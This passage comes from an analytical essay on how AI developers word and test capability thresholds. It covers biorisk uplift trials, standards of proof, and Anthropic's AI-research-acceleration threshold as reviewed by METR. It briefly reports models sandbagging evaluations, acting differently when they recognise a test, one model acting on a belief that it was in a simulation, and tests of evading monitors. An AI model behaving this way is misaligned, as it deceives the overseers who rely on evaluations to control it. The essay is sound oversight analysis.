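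Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the second version. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it. Anthropic warned of a period, possibly a substantial one, when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model had. For the 25 days between, OpenAI's public position satisfied "act unless danger is ruled out" but not "act once danger is shown". OpenAI acted on the weaker evidence, tightening security and pausing internal work with Astra that fell short of the new requirements.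 That seems to have been the right choice, given its later conclusion, but its framework had left the determination to "holistic judgment" and did not specify how sure the company had to be.

The two standards also give developers different reasons to do research. A developer that must act once danger is shown gains nothing by looking hard for it, and if it runs no tests, it may never have to respond. Under the other standard, the developer must respond unless it has a convincing negative result, so it has a reason to fund a good trial.

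The drawback is that convincing negative results get harder to produce as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and crossing the threshold would have required some form of that report. If a commitment demands total certainty, "act unless ruled out" becomes "always act", and testing is pointless. Stating an error rate, such as the 3 percent in the trial, prevents this.

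### Setting the trigger early

A trigger set exactly at the point of danger will usually be met too late. Testers may not bring out everything a model can do, so OpenAI treats any single measurement of a capability as a lower bound. Models also improve between tests, and safeguards take time to build. A *safety buffer* allows for this by placing the trigger short of the danger point.

Anthropic's first policy tried to quantify the buffer, setting it at a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which measures a model's improvement by the increase in training computation that would have produced it. If a company tests after every fourfold increase and the danger point is sixfold beyond the trigger, a model that falls just short of the trigger at one test can't reach the danger point before the next.

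The arithmetic behind the sixfold buffer works, but nobody could measure the buffer. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the number in October 2024. A trigger can therefore contain an exact figure and still be untestable.

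Anthropic's 2025 policy used an easier task as the buffer instead. The concern was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher, but the company would first test whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If it could not, Anthropic would consider the greater ability ruled out. If it could, the company would start testing for the full threshold and aim to have its stricter security in place or nearly so. A researcher can run this kind of test in days, and either result has a stated consequence.

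Buffers cause false alarms because they set the trigger at a point where danger is less likely. By the break-even rule, the response to an early trigger should therefore be less burdensome. Google DeepMind moved in this direction in April 2026 by adding Tracked Capability Levels. According to the summary in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches one of the company's critical levels.

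Anthropic had earlier made the opposite choice, then reversed it. Its first policy required the full ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had specified did not call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. The checkpoint is easier to defend on cost, but a researcher who had spent a year building a test for the old threshold would have found that a positive result now led to more testing instead of the safeguards.

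### The case for leaving some things vague

Experience has made Anthropic sceptical of detailed triggers. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or be much stricter than the danger requires. Its best tests were also changing so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand.

A precise trigger is also open to gaming. A developer that needs no more than one success out of 50 could recruit unsuitable volunteers, or make little effort to show them how to use the model. The model itself might underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. (OpenAI's framework provides for this. If testers can't overcome the sandbagging, the company should assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.)

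Another defence, from Karnofsky, is that vague triggers do little harm while models are weak. A model that fails easy tests is far from the threshold on almost any reading, and a company that waited for thorough definitions might wait for years. This argument was reasonable in December 2024, but it doesn't apply to a model like Astra, which is close enough to the threshold for the choice of reading to matter.

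A developer doesn't need to game a vague trigger, because it can conclude that the model has not "significantly" helped anyone. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its 2026 policy. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should ultimately judge whether the arguments are good enough.

The objection about outdated tests is stronger, but it applies only to the tests. The $50,000 budget, the 10 percent chance of success, the control group and the standard of proof don't go out of date when someone invents a better evaluation. A developer could write those into its policy and list the tests in a separate document that it updates as the science improves. It would need to announce each new test before seeing how its latest model performs on it. It could also let other strong evidence meet the trigger.

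OpenAI already does some of this. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance and then lets its Safety Advisory Group consider all the evidence. However, the framework contains no tests or pass marks, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that readers have to look for them in the documents OpenAI publishes with its models. When a model passes an indicative threshold, the group may find that the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for more research, whatever the score.

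## Testing for the trigger when results are inconclusive

Even a well-written trigger can describe something nobody can test directly, such as whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help. Someone then has to test a substitute and argue from the result to what would happen in the real case. With a cheaper evaluation, more of the conclusion depends on that argument.

| Evaluation | Time it takes | What a strong result leaves open |
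|---|---|---|
| Novices try to make and release a weapon | Nobody can safely run it | Very little |
| Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks | Weeks or months | Whether the real work is harder, and whether the same people could get the materials |
| Novices write a plan and experts grade it | A few days | Whether they could carry out the plan |
| The model answers questions by itself | Very little | Whether a novice would know what to ask and could use the answers |

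### Why failing an easy test is more informative than passing it

A model that fails a biology quiz probably could not coach someone through making a weapon, as Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment explains. A pass is weaker evidence of danger if many harmless models also pass.

As before, a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models pass the quiz 98 percent of the time and harmless ones 10 percent of the time, a fail lowers the chance of danger to about half a percent, and a pass raises it to 71 percent. If models then improve until 90 percent of the harmless ones pass too, a pass raises the chance of danger only from 20 percent to 21. A fail would still lower it to about 5 percent, but fewer than one model in ten would fail. Evaluators call a test *saturated* when models do so well on it that the scores no longer separate them.

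This has happened to most of the quick tests in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, human experts average 22.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7 percent, according to Anthropic's first Risk Report, a February 2026 public assessment of the danger from its models. Yet Anthropic had concluded that Sonnet 3.7, despite easily beating the experts, did not need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The company now reports the score only to show the trend.

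### Switching on ASL-3 without proof of danger

Before Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, it also ran a trial with people because the quick tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the trigger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contract workers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

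The control group scored 25 percent on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same release, scored 42 percent, plus or minus 11 points, and people with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the control score, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for this test. Every participant with Opus 4 still ran into failures that the graders considered critical.

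Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but the margin of error around its score runs from about 2.0 to 3.0 times the control score, which includes the threshold. Any uncertainty about the control group would widen that range. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.1 times, well below the threshold. Consistent with these results, Anthropic felt able to rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

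Other evidence pointed the same way but was inconclusive. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days. They judged that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but that it also made critical errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding.

When it switched on ASL-3, Anthropic said that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed those safeguards. Its policy required them anyway for any model that it could not show to be far enough below the threshold. It added that it might remove them if it later concluded that the model fell short. The company was also ready to act, because, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, it had started building the safeguards while its newest model still didn't require them. (It had amended the security standard shortly beforehand, in Anthropic's *Responsible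 Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May.)

A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether the evaluations supported this decision. The evidence was sufficient reason to act because Anthropic had promised to act unless it could rule danger out. If it had instead promised to act once someone had shown danger, a score below its own threshold would have been a poor reason to do so.

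### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that planning trials are imperfect proxies for laboratory work because they leave out *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that is hard to put into words. Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no sign that Claude helped. But even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

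*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus but use harmless materials. They knew the objective of each task but had to work out the method themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

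The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

There were hints of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a gap that luck alone would produce about 6 percent of the time. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

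The trial was inconclusive mainly because so few participants completed the core tasks. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete them, and had chosen the number of participants accordingly. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

These results don't settle whether the models meet Karnofsky's suggested trigger, a more than 10 percent chance of success. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 13 percent, so the models could be above or below 10 percent even if the tasks were a perfect substitute for the real thing. The sample trigger in the previous section would not be met, because fewer people succeeded with AI than without. But two more successes in the AI group would have reversed that result, so a developer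 using that wording would need a bigger trial or a better rule for comparing the groups.

It is also unclear which way the trial is biased. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, which would make success easier than in real life. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks and would probably learn to use the models better. METR (2026) published an account by one of the trial's authors, who says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

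Shortly before the results came out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. A trial average is weak evidence of what such an unusual person could do. The trial also gives their argument some support, since five novices completed the core tasks without AI.

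### How much the trial changed people's minds

Most experts had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent.

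The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 resulting in at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they saw the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent, though nearly half of those who answered again did not change their estimate. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7 percent.

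These are small changes for a trial that cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although the forecasters ended up agreeing more closely. By the earlier calculations, the trial is valuable to a decision-maker whose break-even point is between 0.2 and 0.7 percent. Someone who would already act at 0.1 percent, or would not act below 2 percent, would do the same thing after either result.

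The results also came late. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to participants partway through, so the researchers were measuring a changing mix of models. METR counts four frontier launches during the eight weeks. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody had tested in a laboratory trial.

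### The grey zone

In February 2026 Anthropic drew a general conclusion from this experience. It had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and passing those tests was not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and a common name for it is the *grey zone*. (The threshold for automating AI research has caused similar trouble.)

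The Risk Report published that month gives three reasons why more testing had not resolved the matter. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. And the company can test its models only on substitutes for the dangerous tasks. A larger trial would not help Anthropic estimate the attackers' skill, and it would give only limited help with the other two problems.

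Test results may not stay inconclusive. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessments, lists Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as having "likely crossed" the threshold for helping novices. It is the only account of that judgement considered here. According to the summary, Anthropic still put the resulting risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

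Inconclusive evidence was enough for Anthropic to adopt its own safeguards because their burden was manageable. The break-even rule shows why the same evidence was less persuasive elsewhere. In the earlier example, the filter was worthwhile above a 1 percent chance of danger and the delay only above 20 percent. If the evidence puts the chance of danger at around 5 percent, a developer should add the filter but has no good argument for asking the whole industry to accept the delay. A rival that started out more sceptical could conclude from the same trials that even the filter was unnecessary.

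Outsiders also could not learn much from Anthropic's use of ASL-3. Anthropic applies it by default to any model that it cannot clear, whether or not the model is dangerous. Other companies therefore learned mostly that Anthropic's tests had stopped giving reassuring results. They had not promised to act on that, and most governments were still waiting for someone to demonstrate the danger.

Anthropic says its internal uncertainty weakened its case to outsiders. It also blames a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, so clearer results might not have persuaded governments.

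### Other ways a test can mislead

People can underestimate a model by using it badly. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can often help with an experiment if it has a photo. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than light users, which suggests the problem was how people used the models, not only how often. Everyone had received just four hours of training. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, especially because developers have since built specialised biology tools on top of general models.

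If a model has memorised a test's answers, its score can overstate its ability. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that test designers try to keep their questions and answers off the public web for this reason. The problem is smaller in trials where people use the model's help, because a fact the model has memorised is still useful to a novice who doesn't know it, and a practical task such as growing cells takes more than reciting an answer.

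A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. For its weapons evaluations, Anthropic uses versions of its models that rarely refuse requests. Its February Risk Report describes checking one such version of Opus 4.6 for sandbagging. Anthropic found no clear sign of it, but admits that sandbagging is difficult to test for directly in many fields. This version was less likely than the ordinary model to mention that it was being tested, though Anthropic believes that both recognise tests about equally often. Evaluators who only count such remarks in the transcripts would therefore underestimate how often the model knows it is being tested.

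A model can also mistake the real world for a test. A 2026 letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of an incident with its Mythos 5 model. The model had worked out that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". According to the company, the earliest such incident went unnoticed for about three months. If a model can make this mistake, its good behaviour in tests that it recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave outside them.

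### Deciding beforehand what an unclear result means

Because unclear results are common, a commitment should state what happens when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic's rule was to treat a model as dangerous until it was cleared. This worked in the sense that Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without anyone having to prove the model was dangerous.

The rule also changed which models Anthropic had reason to test. The company now applies ASL-3 to any model whose general abilities, judged by automated scores, are similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It saves its expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for ordinary protections. This uses testing efficiently, but it gives the company less reason to find out how dangerous its strongest models are. It did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. A default of this kind needs a stated result that would remove the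 safeguards and another that would call for stronger ones. Otherwise the developer can leave the question unresolved indefinitely. For a burdensome response, such as a long delay, the default could also expire on a fixed date unless new evidence arrives.

Agreeing on the test in advance makes it harder to reinterpret an awkward score. Anthropic had a threshold of 2.8 for its planning trial, but a complete rule would also cover what to do when the margin of error includes 2.8. A simple version could let the developer treat a model as safe only if the whole margin lies below the threshold. Opus 4 fails under this rule and Sonnet 4 passes.

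The laboratory trial shows how researchers can honestly change a plan when they have to. After the sessions had ended, Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They did this before they knew which group each participant had been in, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

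Developers can also list the findings that would change their minds. The February Risk Report does this for sabotage by Anthropic's own models. One entry is a score above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. Another is a study showing that a model with dangerous goals could get past all of Anthropic's checks and do serious damage. Outside researchers can use the list to choose which experiment to run. The stated consequence is fairly mild, though, since such a finding would only call the report's conclusions into doubt until someone investigated further.

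The last remedy is to repeat the test on a schedule. In its account of the trial, METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, and more often over time, with quick tests in between. The schedule would not be tied to any particular release. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, would be a natural place to use the results.

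Repeating a trial won't help if each one is too small to detect the effect in question. The forecasters expect the success rate with AI to reach only 11 percent by 2030. If the rate without AI stays at 6.6 percent, a trial would need roughly 700 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the same statistical standard as the original. Detecting a jump from 5 to 25 percent would take only about 50 in each. Whoever plans the next trial should therefore recruit enough people to detect an effect of the size that would trigger a response.

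A schedule also works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. METR's account limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, such as a model available only through the company's own service. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so any test that might change the decision to publish has to finish first.

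## Deciding whether the trigger has been met

Somebody has to decide whether the trigger has been met, even when the estimate behind that decision has a wide margin of error. The people who decide nearly always have something to lose from one of the two answers.

### Who makes the call

Company staff make the first judgement, because they run the evaluations and write up the results. They know the evidence better than anyone else, but they may own shares in the company, and a finding against a new model can delay work that their colleagues have spent months on.

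Executives usually have the final say. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had shown that a model was below a threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. These people are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals. If they wrongly decide that a model has met a trigger, the delay hurts their own company, but if they wrongly decide that it hasn't, most of the harm falls on other people.

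A board can overrule the executives but depends on them for information. Anthropic's board is unusual because a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of its directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. On most other matters the founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. Neither power lets the trustees decide for themselves whether a model has met a threshold.

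An outside reviewer earns nothing from a model's release but needs the developer's cooperation to see the evidence. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed several of the decisions described below, acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it free access to their models. A reviewer who embarrasses a company might lose that access. A reviewer could also be biased towards finding risks, since an organisation that exists to inform the public about AI risks gets more attention when it finds one.

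A regulator has no sales at stake and can have legal power to demand evidence, though its leaders answer to politicians. No regulator made any of the decisions below.

### What counted as speeding up AI research

The longest record of such decisions concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can build safeguards against them. Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times, and different findings would have met each version.

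| Wording | A finding that would have met it | A finding that would not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level: the model can fully automate entry-level AI research | A model does everything a new researcher does, though the company's progress is no faster | Senior researchers work much faster with a model that can't do a junior's job alone |
| March 2025, higher level: the model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | AI's contributions make new models improve far faster than before | A model replaces junior researchers but progress stays steady |
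| February 2026: AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Capabilities advance twice as fast or, on another reading, researchers become twice as productive | A model replaces junior researchers without doubling either |
| April 2026: the same, but counting only overall progress in capabilities | Capabilities advance twice as fast because of AI | Researchers become twice as productive, and capabilities advance a quarter faster |
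| July 2026: Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling | Forecasts show AI doubling the pace with models that don't exist yet | The pace doubles only because the company bought more computers |

The April change looks like tidying up, and Anthropic said that it did not significantly alter the policy's substance. But the two readings it separated are very far apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.)

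A model's capabilities depend on how much computation goes into training it and how efficiently the developer's methods use that computation. If each has been responsible for half of past progress, and AI speeds up only improvements in methods, then methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

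Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their work does not double the rate at which they find better methods. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work to find better methods two or three times as fast. Cotra suggests that the real figure is now perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

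In the same model, if AI doubles researchers' productivity, methods improve about 41 percent faster and capabilities as a whole about 20 to 28 percent faster. So a company that used the productivity reading would have met the February threshold long before one that used the overall-progress reading. By autumn 2026, Cotra reports, Anthropic's staff were informally estimating that internal models had sped up their work about twelvefold. Even if they were exaggerating badly, their productivity had more than doubled. Someone who in March had designed a study of researchers' productivity would have learned in April that the result could not meet the trigger, even if Anthropic had always meant overall progress, as it maintains.

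The July version is more elaborate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article, sets out its two routes. The threshold is met if a model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, and several conditions apply to this second route:

- The comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
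- Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The decision-maker must make another judgement for each condition. The choice of baseline alone can determine the outcome in a close case. For example, if the pace is 2.1 times the past average, but the fastest period before AI helped was 10 percent faster than that average, the speed-up that counts toward the threshold is only 1.9 times.

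### February to September 2026: below the threshold

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two 2025 levels, based on the assessments it called more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later its new policy took effect and it published its first Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

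METR reviewed that argument in May and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could automate all of it.

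METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which it still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

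So the February judgment was probably right, but a reader of the report had no good way to confirm it. A weak argument for a true conclusion does little damage while models are far from the threshold. It becomes dangerous if the company uses the same argument a few months later, when the conclusion may no longer be true.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, and it still rated the risk as low but with less conviction. Anthropic now had to estimate how fast a whole series of models was improving and how much of that speed came from AI, as well as what one model could do.

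In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also seen the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report.

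A year at 1.97 times the old pace contains only 11 days' less progress than a year at twice the old pace, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2", which seems plainly right. Both are accurate, but someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

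These positions are compatible because they rest on different standards of proof. If the speed-up probably fell short of 2 but might not have, a rule of "act once someone has shown it" would not require action, while a rule of "act unless someone has ruled it out" would. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the second rule, under which the private August estimate would have been enough to require action.

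Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its next two assessments, both reported in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reported that the model's effect on the speed of the company's research was "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

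### November: two documents, a day apart

METR, meanwhile, had been making its own estimate inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks between August and October studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

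The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Benchmark scores may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

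Whether the trigger has been met also depends on how the 80 percent is counted. By METR's main measure, the pace was about 1.9 times the old one. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of that increase, it would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times by itself. The July wording would allow this, since it requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling. But the phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the September system card could mean that AI has to double the pace on its own. At the same 80 percent share, the total pace would then have to reach 2.25 times the old one. A company could switch between these readings without anyone noticing.

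Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had to disclose its risks to investors. Zinner traces how one paragraph of that disclosure changed over two weeks. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had occurred in the past and added that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for later models and on how fast its work was advancing in general, not on the behaviour of the models it already had.

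Anthropic's latest release at the time was Claude Mythos 5.2, and its system card carries the previous day's date. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

Both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Suppose Mythos 5.2 has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, and Anthropic forecasts that the model's successor will raise it to 2.3 times. The company has then met the threshold, because its policy counts an expected doubling, even though Mythos 5.2 has not caused one.

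Any trigger based on observed pace has a built-in delay, and letting a forecast count avoids it. Anthropic conceded in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators".

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic's judgements about its thresholds "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz conceded that most of them turn out well, but objected to the decision on Mythos 5.2. METR had just put the acceleration at around 1.9, perhaps as high as 3.

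The objection has some force even if the two documents are consistent. The pace of progress isn't a property of any single model, so a model-by-model answer was of limited use. Someone who read only the system card would have thought the threshold was still unmet. When Zinner looked two days after the filing, there was no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A researcher who wanted to know whether the trigger had been met had to read an amendment to a share prospectus. The company could have avoided the confusion by giving two answers in every system card, one for the model and one for the company.

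### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's determination is based on expectations that the public has not seen. Its filing doesn't include the names of the future models, or the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR saw some forecasts, but Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing information that included "forecasts of metrics for future models".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, this includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it also includes the analysis of what might slow progress. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems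 build better AI systems, which then build better ones again.) So an outsider can check parts of the argument that the pace has roughly doubled, but has to take METR's word that AI is the main cause and that nothing obvious will stop the trend. The July threshold depends on both of these last two claims.

Even the doubling is hard to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz observes that someone with only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but independent researchers cannot test them without the company's permission.

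Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if AI progress is already too fast, publishing such information would make the problem worse. But the same reason could also be used to justify redacting evidence that made the company look careless, and a reader can't tell which kind of information was removed.

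More disclosure might not have settled the matter either. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An outsider with the complete file would probably have estimated a figure of around 2, with a wide margin of error, but could have seen which assumptions pushed it up or down.

### Pressure to find that nothing has happened

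Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has said that when a capability would trigger burdensome requirements under a commitment, the people judging the evidence face pressure to declare that the company's models lack it. He also says that this pressure did not lead to any unreasonable judgments.

That assurance comes from an employee with close ties to the company's leadership, and nothing in the public record contradicts it. But it is less comforting than it sounds, because the evidence allows estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and a reasonable person can put the speed-up on either side of 2. Pressure can therefore do harm even if the company makes a reasonable call, by influencing which one it makes.

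The August report may be an example. Anthropic's central estimate was just under the threshold, but it thought the true value could plausibly be over. It published only the first of these, which did not require it to act. This does not prove that anyone gave way to pressure, because the company also believed that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But people who honestly try to be accurate can still leave out such a possibility when acknowledging it would be burdensome.

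A sharp threshold makes the problem worse, because a tiny change in the analysis can move the estimate from 1.97 to 2.00 and so determine the company's whole response. If some measures began at 1.5, more at 1.75 and the rest at 2, shading the estimate by a few hundredths would gain the company much less.

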